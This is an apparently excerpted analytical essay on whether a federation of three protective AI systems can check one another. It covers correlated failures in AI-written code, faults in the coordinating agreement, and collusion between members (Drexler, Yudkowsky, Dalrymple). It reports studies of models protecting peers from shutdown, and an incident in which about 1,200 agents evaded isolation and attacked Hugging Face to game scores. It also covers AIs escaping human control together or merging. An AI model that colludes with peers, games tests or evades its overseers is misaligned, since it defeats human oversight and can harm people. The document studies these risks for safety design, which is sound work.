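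*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) also repeats the Knight–Leveson experiment, using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs by themselves. The agents used models from several companies and wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million cases.

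At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, against about 115 expected by chance. That comparison understates how far shared failures exceeded chance, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Among the programs written in Rust, about five coincidences were expected by chance and 419 occurred. Using a different company's agent often didn't help. Of the 158 pairs from different agents for which Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

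The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than needed.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419. Voting worked very well against faults peculiar to one program, but much less well against the fault that many programs shared.

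A broader study of code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems and compared the reliability gained by majority voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the expected gain and groups of five achieved 44 per cent, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

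None of these tests involved a task like monitoring the world for weapons, and the models' developers weren't trying to make their systems fail differently, as a federation's builders could. But the results are strong evidence that systems don't fail independently just because separate companies built them, and that a design that assumes independence will be far less safe than it appears.

### What A, B and C could share

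In the model federation, a different organisation builds each member and each runs on its own hardware. That still leaves many possible common causes:

- *Training data.* The builders would probably use much of the same public text and scientific literature. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives this as one reason why different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. A false result about a pathogen could mislead all three members, and somebody might plant one on purpose.
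- *Methods.* Developers often start from the same base models, or train a new model on an older one's outputs. They also use the same tests, so a flaw that those tests don't look for could survive in every member.
- *Hardware and suppliers.* Three separate data centres may contain chips from one factory, and three surveillance networks may buy sensors from one company. The rival powers with shared satellites had this problem.
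- *Evidence.* A passes its evidence about a laboratory to B and C. If A's data are wrong and B only re-examines the same data, B's vote adds little.
- *Attackers.* An input designed to fool one model often fools others too, so one enemy could disable several members with the same trick.

The members would also apply the same rules, and so share any error in them.

Attackers differ from the other causes because they search for weaknesses. In the earlier example, each member fails in 1 per cent of cases and a tenth of those failures are shared, so a weapon builder who picks a disguise at random deceives all three members about once in a thousand attempts. If the builder instead steals a copy of A and tries disguises on it until one works, the chance that this disguise deceives the whole federation is one in ten, because a tenth of the disguises that fool A also fool B and C. Failure rates measured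 on random cases, as in nearly all of the experiments above, are therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker would succeed.

Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. The drafters could require different chip makers, separate sensors, and that B collect some evidence of its own before voting. They could also require the builders to use different designs, rather than hope that separate teams will produce them. But the members would still share one scientific literature, because a member that ignored most of it to stay independent would judge laboratories poorly.

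Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. They note that hardware engineers search for shared failure modes and redesign the system to remove them, rather than relying on chance to prevent such accidents. The federation's builders could do the same, but they would have to show one another enough of their designs to find the overlaps, and might then start to copy one another.

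### The argument for diverse groups

Two papers from 2026 argue for a future with many different AI agents instead of one. One of them, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026), focuses on scientific discovery. It argues that diverse groups explore more possible solutions, keep unpopular ideas alive longer, and let some members be cautious while others take risks.

For decades most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A more uniform group of researchers might have abandoned it altogether.

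This is a good reason to want different kinds of AI in a laboratory, but a weaker reason to expect a federation to be reliable. In science, one person with the right answer can eventually convince the others, and a delay of a few decades, though harmful, doesn't kill everyone. In the federation, a lone member with the right answer loses the vote. The Colombian test had the same problem, since a correct answer was almost always present but often outvoted.

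*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) objects to designing AI as though each system will act alone on a world that doesn't respond. In its example, restaurant-booking AIs make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has done its job.

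Trivedi and colleagues want developers to build AI for a world of many agents that adapt to one another. Their example also shows that a federation could fail without any member failing. Suppose A monitors the black market by posing as a buyer of laboratory equipment. B notices the purchases and reports a weapon project, and C, which examines the same purchases, agrees. Each has done its task correctly, yet the federation is about to raid a laboratory that doesn't exist. Training the members together might prevent such accidents, but it would also give them more in common, and they might learn to cooperate in ways that defeat the checks.

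Diversity can be useful even when it doesn't improve the vote. Suppose that A and B share a tenth of their failures as before, but the builders redesign C so that it fails independently of both, still in 1 per cent of cases. The majority is still wrong roughly once in 800 cases, because A and B form a majority by themselves. To improve the vote, the builders would also have to reduce the failures that A and B share. But all three members now fail together only about once in 90,000 cases, instead of once in a thousand. When the federation is wrong, at least one member, usually C, will nearly always be on record as disagreeing.

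The model agreement makes little use of this. It lets C audit the decision, but A and B can close the laboratory before C finishes the audit. If the majority had to wait for C's objections and answer them with new evidence, a correct dissenter would have some chance of changing the result. The delay would also give the makers of a real pathogen more time to release it.

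## Whether the coordinating agreement is the new single point of failure

Even if the federation's members shared no hardware, data or training method, a mistake in their coordinating agreement would affect all of them. Voting would not catch the mistake, because it detects members that break the rules, and here every member is following them.

An agreement can be called a component, even though it is a text rather than a machine, because one badly worded clause could by itself let a pathogen out or close a vaccine plant, much as one broken fuel line can stop both engines of an aircraft.

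### How each clause can fail

The list of forbidden weapons could leave one out. Suppose the drafters ban engineered microbes that can infect humans, and a laboratory later designs a fungus that kills wheat, rice and maize. The fungus can't infect anybody, but it could starve most of humanity. A, B and C all find the laboratory, understand what it is making, and correctly report that the list does not cover it.

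The list could also ban too much. Some researchers hope to protect wild animals with vaccines that spread from one animal to the next, because nobody can inject every bat in a cave. A ban on engineered viruses that spread by themselves would cover these vaccines too. The federation would enforce a bad entry more reliably than a single system would. If each member independently misapplies the list in 1 per cent of cases, a single system would mistakenly allow the vaccine project about once in 100 times, and the two-out-of-three vote about once in 3,400.

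People who draft real agreements face the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the scale of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research. Limiting scale is attractive because inspectors can measure it. But if better methods tripled what developers could get from the same amount of computation each year, after three years they could get 27 times as much without exceeding a fixed limit. The restriction on research is therefore important to the proposal, though research is much harder to measure.

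A bad standard of evidence could paralyse the members even when their judgement is perfect. Suppose the agreement requires them to be 95 per cent sure that a site is making a weapon before they close it. They find 20 suspicious sites and correctly judge that each has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a weapon, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site hides a weapon is about 88 per cent, but no site comes near the standard, so all 20 stay open. With a standard of 10 per cent, the members would close all 20, of which 18 on average would be innocent. A better clause might let them inspect every site before closing any, but the drafters would have to think of that in advance.

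Whoever controls the amendment rule can change everything else in the agreement. Suppose an amendment needs the approval of two of the three organisations that built the members. A government gains influence over two of them and uses it to add encryption software to the list of forbidden weapons. A, B and C confirm that both organisations approved the change and start closing messaging companies. The government does not need to deceive or tamper with any of the three systems. A stricter rule would make such capture harder, but it would also leave honest mistakes, such as the missing fungus, in place for longer.

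In an emergency, the voting rule may produce no decision. Suppose A votes to close a laboratory where a pathogen is being made, B votes against, and an attacker has cut C off from the others. The laboratory stays open, so the pathogen's makers only need to isolate one member when the other two disagree. But if a tie closed the laboratory instead, anyone who could isolate one member and convince another could shut down whatever they liked. Slow votes can have the same effect as missing ones. If B and C each need ten hours to gather their own evidence and the makers will release the pathogen in six, A won't get a second vote in time to stop them.

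The members also need a way to know that a vote is genuine. Suppose all three use the same program to verify one another's messages, and an outsider discovers how to forge B's signature. A votes to close a laboratory, while B and C vote against. A then receives a forged "yes" from B, concludes it has the two votes it needs, and acts. If the members later audit the decision with the same program, the forgery will look genuine again.

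Drafters could guard against some of these faults by adding backups, as engineers do for unreliable parts. They could give the members two separate channels built by different people and require every vote to arrive by both. Backing up the list would be harder, but three teams could each write one, and the members would close a site if at least two lists banned what it was making. If each team had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a given weapon, the chance that two or more would miss it would be about 2.8 per cent. The teams might well miss the same weapons, though, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes in the same parts of the missile problem.

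The members would still need to share one rule, that two lists are enough. Without any shared rule, they would be three systems acting alone. But this rule could be short enough for people to check thoroughly, unlike a complete account of dangerous biology. Duplication can therefore make the single point of failure much smaller, but can't remove it.

### A separate enforcer

Even a well-written agreement is of little use if the members can ignore it, so something has to uphold it. Bostrom discusses this problem in *Superintelligence* when he considers unification by treaty. Rival powers could all gain by ending their arms races, but each has reason to fear that the others will cheat, so a treaty needs a way to verify and enforce compliance.

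One solution is a separate enforcer. It must be stronger than A to stop A from breaking the agreement, and stronger than A and B combined to stop them from breaking it together. An enforcer that strong can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, so the federation has acquired the all-powerful system that its supporters wanted to avoid. The advantage is that everyone can see where the single point of failure is and concentrate their checks on it.

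The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes such an enforcer. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI is loyal to its makers, while the leading Chinese AI secretly cares nothing for China. The two systems bargain in private, and the American one gets most of the resources in space because it is stronger. Neither trusts the other to keep the deal, so they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. No later order or retraining can displace this purpose. Both countries then replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI.

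In the story, the scheme works even if each side hides some old chips. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat Consensus-1 at home. This binds both sides about as firmly as anything could. But Consensus-1 is a single design with one set of instructions, so a flaw in it would exist in both countries, and the story gives nobody a way to amend it.

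In this story, the Chinese AI tells its government that it has negotiated a peace treaty, but the mechanism that enforces this public treaty also secretly enforces the private one. Inspectors could confirm that every chip ran the agreed AI and still be wrong about what that AI would do. In the scenario's other ending, neither original system is loyal to humans, and their jointly designed successor inherits the goals of both and has no rival.

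In the story of Consensus-1, a treaty AI, the two countries would not have to trust each other, but they would have to trust Consensus-1, which was designed by the two systems it has to restrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story a forecast rather than a recommendation, and it is not evidence that anyone could build such an AI.

Kokotajlo's team has since recommended a looser arrangement. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and keeps the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders can check their work. Unlike Consensus-1, a reversible deal would let the parties repair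 a bad clause. It might also make leaving easier, so they would need another reason to stay.

### Members that guard one another

Each member might stay in the agreement because it expects the others to punish it for leaving or cheating. But somebody must make sure the others carry out the punishment. This is the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards, and answering it seems to require an endless series of guards, each watching the one below.

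In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes up Juvenal's question and points out that three guards can be enough if they form a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so there is no chief guard whom a thief could bribe. The model federation has more checks than this, since each member audits both of the others.

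However, Hurwicz says the circle succeeds on the condition that being watched is enough to make a guard honest. This is a lot to assume, because a guard who sees a theft must also be willing and able to act on it.

He also rejects a common argument that some agreements need no enforcement. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, and some economists say it enforces itself. Hurwicz replies that the argument covers only choices the rules allow. People may also have illegal choices, and he calls the game that includes them the "true game". A's legal choices include voting yes, voting no and auditing the others, but A might also fabricate data, raid a site alone or copy itself onto hidden hardware. A proof that no member could gain by changing its vote would not cover these.

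For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when illegal choices are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. He thinks it is too much to require this whatever the other parties do, because even a party that normally obeys the law may have little reason to do so once everyone else is breaking it. Mutual guarding therefore depends on what the guards expect of one another.

Some aids that Hurwicz mentions could make a federation less dependent on those expectations. One is mechanical, like the devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The federation's builders could fit the equipment for disabling weapons sites with a lock that needs keys from two members. Another aid is people he calls "intervenors", who uphold rules out of conviction and have the power to make others behave. If C were an intervenor, it might act against a breach even at a loss to itself.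 Hurwicz also regards voters who can dismiss officials as guardians above all the others, but the model federation has no electorate.

The political scientist Barry Weingast applies similar reasoning to constitutions in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He argues that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power. He treats policing those limits as a coordination problem among citizens, who find it hard to solve without some central direction because they are in different positions.

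An invented example shows how such a problem could arise in the federation. A breaks the agreement and tries to dominate the other two, who can stop it only if both resist. Resisting costs a member 1 unit of whatever it values, and living under A's domination costs it 3. The results for B are:

| | C resists | C stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| B resists | B loses 1 | B loses 4 |
| B stands aside | B loses 3 | B loses 3 |

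B does better to resist if it thinks the chance that C will resist is greater than one in three, and better to stand aside if it thinks the chance is lower. C faces the same choice about B.

Suppose B and C each start by putting this chance at 90 per cent, and growing doubts lower it to 40 per cent. They would still resist, so A still keeps the agreement. But if the figure falls to 30 per cent, both will stand aside and A can do as it likes, even though no machine has broken, no member has acquired new goals, and the agreement's wording is the same. Someone who judged the federation only by its conduct would have had no warning.

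Even an ambiguous breach could create this kind of doubt. If B isn't sure whether C regards A's latest raid as illegal, it may hold back, and C may hold back for the same reason. A clear text reduces this danger because B and C can each predict what the other will regard as a breach. So the wording that could lead all three members into the same mistake also helps two of them stop the third.

A could also exploit the members' different positions by giving B 2.5 units to stand aside. B would then lose only 0.5 under A's domination, compared with 1 if it joined C in resisting, so it would stand aside even if it were certain that C would fight.

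A similar reversal could undo the moral code that Bostrom describes, which spreads because joining benefits each new member once enough others have joined. If enough members leave, staying may no longer benefit the rest, who would then have reason to leave too. An enemy might therefore be able to break a self-enforcing agreement by making its members doubt one another, even if there is no central authority to capture.

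### The failure of the Holesky test network

The difference between a correct rule and a correctly applied one mattered in February 2025, when Holesky, a test network for Ethereum, split in two. Developers used Holesky to try out changes before making them on the main network. Ethereum is a public record of payments and contracts that many computers maintain together, with no central operator. Participants called validators put down a deposit and vote on each new block of entries, and a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits support it. Operators can choose among several programs written by different teams, partly so that a bug in one doesn't stop the network.

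On 24 February, shortly after the Pectra upgrade took effect on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, users began to report errors. Developers found the cause within an hour, according to *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, a post-mortem by Sigma Prime, a company that writes Ethereum software. Three programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had accepted an invalid block because they had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. Two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected the block. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that the network then split into two chains, and the invalid one was dominant.

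All three programs had the wrong address, but some used a default of all zeros and others used the main network's address. They shared an omission. EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* traces it to some programs not allowing for the different deposit addresses on Ethereum's various networks. A search for identical mistakes in the three programs could have missed the shared omission.

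According to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block 28 Feb 2025* (2025), a running log for operators, so many validators had followed the wrong chain that the network struggled to build a stable one even after the programs were corrected. Ethereum fines validators that sign conflicting votes, so as a safeguard their software keeps a record of past votes and blocks any new vote that contradicts them. Part of the trouble was that this record could stop validators that had honestly voted for the wrong chain from voting for the right one. EthStaker first told operators to leave the safeguard on, because fines were making the network less stable, but on 28 February it told them to remove it.

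People had to agree on the repair. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) describes a video meeting on 27 February at which developers coordinated a recovery plan. Blocks on Holesky were becoming final again by 18 March, according to Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025), so the interruption lasted between four and 22 days. But so many validators had left, or were waiting to leave, that clearing the queue would take about a year. The developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, for the tests that Holesky could no longer support.

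The written rules specified the right address, but most of the network enforced a wrong version of them. This is closer to a common-cause failure of members than to a badly drafted clause, but it happened because the rules had changed. Pectra made the programs that process transactions responsible for reading deposits from that address, so an old setting began to affect which blocks were valid. A federation could have the same trouble on the day an amendment takes effect, even if its members had agreed for years.

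The fines are also a warning for drafters, because punishing an auditor that contradicts itself, though it seems sensible, could deter C from admitting an honest mistake. The Holesky incident can also count as a success for rehearsal, since it revealed the fault on a test network before the upgrade reached the main one. A federation could likewise rehearse its amendments in simulation, although the simulation might leave out a detail that matters.

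### Dual control of computing power

A 2026 proposal for governing advanced AI would create a central enforcer that states could stop. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure sites, develop AI there, and cut off states that broke the rules. The states would hold remote off switches for the chips, and a minority of states, perhaps about 30 per cent, could use them against the body's wishes. As a last resort, a state with missiles could strike the sites, which would be in remote areas to limit the harm.

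The low threshold makes it difficult for a coalition to protect a dangerous project. Suppose there are ten member states, so three can stop the body. If the body goes wrong and each state independently has an even chance of voting to stop it, at least three will vote to stop it about 95 per cent of the time. If six votes were needed, the states would stop it only about 38 per cent of the time.

The low threshold also makes it more likely that the body will be stopped by mistake. If each of the ten states has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop it, at least three will do so in about one case in 90, while six would do so in fewer than one case in 300,000. When the body is only training new AI systems, a mistaken stop causes some delay, so the low threshold seems worth the risk. The trade-off would be much worse for A, B and C. If any three states could switch off a protective federation,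 the makers of a pathogen would have to deceive only three governments to remove everyone's protection.

The proposal handles the capture of an enforcer better than Consensus-1, because whoever captured the body would not control the states' switches. It also eases Weingast's coordination problem, since three states can act without waiting to see what the other seven will do. But the switches would be a new common component. Someone who learned to trigger them could stop most of the world's advanced computing at once, and someone who learned to disable them would leave the states with only their missiles. The missiles don't depend on the body or the switches, but using them might start a war.

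### Failures removed, moved and added

A federation can prevent some failures that a single protective AI system cannot, because two members can outvote a third that fails. A thief who steals A also does not gain control of B and C. Any weakness that the members share reduces these advantages.

A federation can still be wrong about what to prevent, but the mistakes would be in the agreement instead of in one system's goals, which is probably an improvement. A lone system's idea of a weapon is encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, whereas biologists, lawyers and hostile critics can read a list of weapons and test it on old cases before anyone relies on it. This advantage shrinks if the wording is vague, because the members then have to interpret it, and their interpretations may be as hard to inspect as a lone system's goals.

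The agreement also adds failures that a lone system does not have. Votes can tie or be forged, and members can stop expecting the others to resist a breach. Changing a rule also requires several programs to adopt the new one in the same way at the same moment.

Invented figures show how the risks might compare. Suppose a lone system has a 1 per cent chance of failing through malfunction and another 1 per cent chance of failing because its goals are wrong, for a total of about 2 per cent. In a federation whose members share a tenth of their failures, the vote goes wrong in about 0.125 per cent of cases. If the agreement is as likely to be wrong as the lone system's goals, and the new kinds of failure add 0.1 per cent, the federation's total risk is about 1.2 per cent.

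On these figures the federation is clearly safer, but the agreement accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. Adding two more members would reduce the total by only about 0.02 percentage points, while halving the chance of a mistake in the agreement would reduce it by 0.5. Once three reasonably different members are in place, the builders would do better to work on the list of weapons, the standard of evidence and rehearsals of each amendment than to add a fourth or fifth member.

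## Whether the members keep checking each other

The risk estimates so far are based on the assumption that A, B and C audit one another honestly. They might instead collude, cooperating against the purpose of the checks. If A fabricates evidence against a laboratory and B notices but votes with A anyway, the checks fail even though B's judgement is sound. Collusion is worse than correlated errors among honest systems because colluding members can try to hide what they have done. The checks would also end if the members merged into one system, or if one grew too strong for the others to restrain.

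### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that several superintelligent systems would not inevitably act together against humans, contrary to what many people who worry about AI assume. In 2022 he adapted the argument for an online discussion in which Yudkowsky answered him. He restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

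Drexler's argument is about how people could get a reliable answer from "oracles" they don't trust, meaning AI systems that answer questions but do not act in the world. As in his open agency model, some systems could propose answers while others looked for faults. A false answer gets through only if the proposers and critics all support the same lie, so a single critic can stop it by exposing it.

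He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column shows how the model federation compares.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Model federation |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Three members |
| Some participants are enough | It fails unless all take part | Two members are enough |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Different builders, same task |
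| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Members share evidence and audit one another |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, little to observe | Votes go on for years in full view |
| Everyone knows all of this | Participants don't know their strategic situation | Members know the agreement and watch the world |

On almost every condition, the model federation is closer to the first column. Drexler could therefore be right about oracles, and A, B and C could still collude within a year. The drafters could move the federation towards the second column by splitting up the work inside each member. For instance, 20 separate critics could each see one case file, without knowing who else had seen it or remembering earlier cases.

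Extra members help only if the rules force a conspiracy to include many of them. Suppose each system has an independent 20 per cent chance of being willing to collude. With three members, the chance that a majority of at least two are willing is about 10 per cent. With 20 members and a majority of 11 required, the chance that enough are willing falls to about one in 1,800. But if any two of the 20 could authorise an intervention, that chance would be 93 per cent.

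### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought it was hubris to expect such arrangements to work on systems much smarter than their designers. If 20 such systems could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he expected them to find a way to cooperate. Each could work out the range of ways the others might think, then cooperate with those likely to do the same, so they would not need to meet or exchange promises.

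Humans would be left out because they can't model the AIs well enough to take part in this kind of conditional cooperation. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they wouldn't need 20 AIs watching one another, because they could negotiate with a single AI.

If he is right, the 20 per cent chances above are not independent. B and C could follow A's reasoning for colluding as well as A could, so all three would probably reach the same conclusion. If the federation added 17 more members, they might collude too.

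Drexler replied that his opponents had taken on too little of the burden of proof. He claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, and describing one that fails doesn't refute this. Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that people could find such a set using present training methods, which produce huge arrays of numbers that nobody understands.

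Drexler's standard is reasonable for deciding whether the idea deserves research. Yudkowsky's doubt is more relevant to someone deciding whether to switch on a federation, who needs to know about the particular systems in it.

Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagreed about what weaker systems could achieve. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from the stronger AIs that others would soon build. Drexler answered that they could help people design and build defences in advance, so that whatever stronger systems planned would have little effect.

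Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds at all. He expected even this to fail, but thought it safer than having AIs monitor each other, because monitoring requires them to be good at reasoning about minds and deception. The federation can't avoid this problem, because its members cannot audit each other for signs of betrayal without understanding how an AI might betray its makers, and they could use that knowledge to betray their own.

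### Whether the members' conflict is constant-sum

Members that were true enemies would have a reason to expose one another. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. A participant in the 2022 discussion argued that two AIs with different long-term goals are in such a game, because each wants to remake the universe in its own way. Another participant disagreed, and Yudkowsky endorsed the second participant's view.

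Let control of the universe be worth 1 to A and 1 to B, and suppose humans can still switch both of them off.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last total is lower, so the game is not constant-sum, and both AIs gain by avoiding that outcome. If they escape human control together and then toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. The game would be constant-sum only if A disliked B's victory as much as it liked its own, so that winning was worth 1, losing −1, and being switched off 0. The coin toss would then also be worth 0 on average, so A would gain nothing by cooperating.

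The first participant replied that the bottom row is very unlikely in the long run, because such a conflict always ends with a winner. Humans are then just a third player, and A is as likely to join them against B as to join B against them. Any alliance between A and B would be temporary, because one of them would eventually be strong enough to overpower the other.

That might describe the distant future, but a federation has to work while people can still switch its members off. War would also destroy resources that both sides want, which lowers the total again. The critics of the constant-sum view therefore seem to be right, which means A and B have something to gain from colluding, though people might still be able to offer one of them a better deal.

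Suppose a conspiracy between A and B succeeds 80 per cent of the time if neither reports it, so each member's half of the prize is worth 0.4 on average. People promise 0.3 to any member that reports a conspiracy, and a member that stays silent while the other reports gets nothing. If B is sure that A will stay silent, B will too. But if B thinks A is more than 25 per cent likely to report, B does better to report as well.

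Small doubts could therefore break up a conspiracy, just as they could stop B and C from resisting a breach by A. Yudkowsky's view implies that superintelligent members would have few such doubts, because they could predict one another. The members would also have to believe the promise, and one that expected to be far stronger than humans next year might see no reason to settle for 0.3.

The builders might try to give two members exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky agreed that at least one of such a pair might have an incentive to betray the other, but he thought building the pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than present methods allow. He also called the idea dangerous, since if one member wanted people to flourish, the other would want them not to.

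### Dalrymple's middle view

David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, accepts part of each argument. Drexler has convinced him that people could make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles of systems. For two players without constraints, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects collusion to become nearly certain as the players become more superintelligent. His example is debate, a safety proposal in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge.

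Two members of the model federation are enough to form a conspiracy, so on Dalrymple's view the federation is in roughly the same position as a debate, unless its builders restrict how the members communicate and what they know.

Dalrymple also favours jobs in which an AI's cleverness affects the speed of the work but not its correctness. For example, an AI could suggest where to look for a mathematical proof while a simple program checks every step. A bad suggestion would waste time, but it couldn't make a false proof pass. Such suggestions would also be a poor way for AIs to coordinate with one another. The federation could use this method to check its own software, but not to decide whether a building is a vaccine plant, because no simple program can check that.

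### Evidence from present AI systems

Current models sometimes cooperate against their instructions without being asked. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted improperly to protect the other model. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting the peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

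In several of the tasks, one model graded another, which is fairly close to B auditing A. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), found the same tendency in five of the models, but its samples were too small to confirm how strong the effect was.

The replication also confirmed that models protect a peer more when they have a good record of working with it. If the same is true of A, B and C, each successful year together would make them worse at auditing each other. The builders might have to erase the members' records of past cooperation or regularly replace the auditing systems. The federation would lose some of its experience either way.

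The replication counts against loyalty to other AIs as the explanation. In the four models compared, protection of an AI from shutdown did not differ significantly from protection of a human employee from being fired. An auditor that is lenient towards everyone is less alarming than one that favours AIs over people, but it could still pass A's fabricated evidence.

The replication also found no clear trend that could be extrapolated to superintelligence. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, further training changed the kinds of misconduct but barely changed the total.

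A much larger case of unprompted cooperation occurred in July 2026, during a test of computer-security skills at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

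Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they shared an interest in getting passing scores anyway. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. But the cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to read the enormous transcripts, and they warn that these systems are often unreliable, so some of the detailed figures may be wrong.

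Having 1,200 participants did not prevent collusion here. But most of the agents were instances of one model, and they had the same problem, could communicate, and did not need everybody's help with their projects. These are among the conditions under which Drexler expects collusion, and in 2022 he had already said that designers should treat copies as a single source of information for some purposes. The incident is therefore a strong warning against a federation of copies, but weaker evidence about a federation whose members differ. The agents were also assigned to break into test software, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what dedicated auditors would have done.

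These results only partly apply to superintelligent members. They show that systems can start protecting or helping one another without superhuman intelligence and without being asked. But the experiments on peer protection don't test Yudkowsky's argument, which is about self-interest, because a model that saved its peer got no reward for it. Good behaviour in present models would be only mildly reassuring, since a superintelligent member could be much better at predicting its peers and at hiding what it did with them.

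### Merger

Members with different goals might go further than collusion and replace themselves with a single AI. The computer engineer Wei Dai explains why in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008), which begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but permanently have to manage people who may not act in the owners' interests.

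Two AIs could avoid the management cost as well by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs and giving it all their information and property. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI systems serving different owners may decide to share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function, since competition between them could be very bad for some of the people they serve. He calls the choice between one superintelligent system and several a dilemma, because nobody can predict how several would interact, while one would have absolute power over humanity. If the systems merged in this way, people would exchange the unpredictability of several systems for the absolute power of one, possibly without having any say.

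Later writers call this a values handshake. *Value handshakes*, a LessWrong entry, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which two AIs from different galaxies meet and agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They both rewrite themselves as a new AI that pursues a 60–40 mixture of their goals. Neither risks defeat, and the new AI can put each resource to the use it suits best.

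*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the terms of a bargain like this depend on strength rather than fairness. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war, on terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. If C were the only member that cared about people, and A and B could easily defeat it, the merged goal would give little weight to people's interests.

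A merger could also cancel out some mistakes in the members' goals. A more hopeful participant in the 2022 discussion imagined one AI that wants to preserve humans but remove their pleasure, and another that wants to preserve them but increase it. A natural compromise would be to preserve humans and leave their pleasure alone. This works only if the goals are wrong in different ways.

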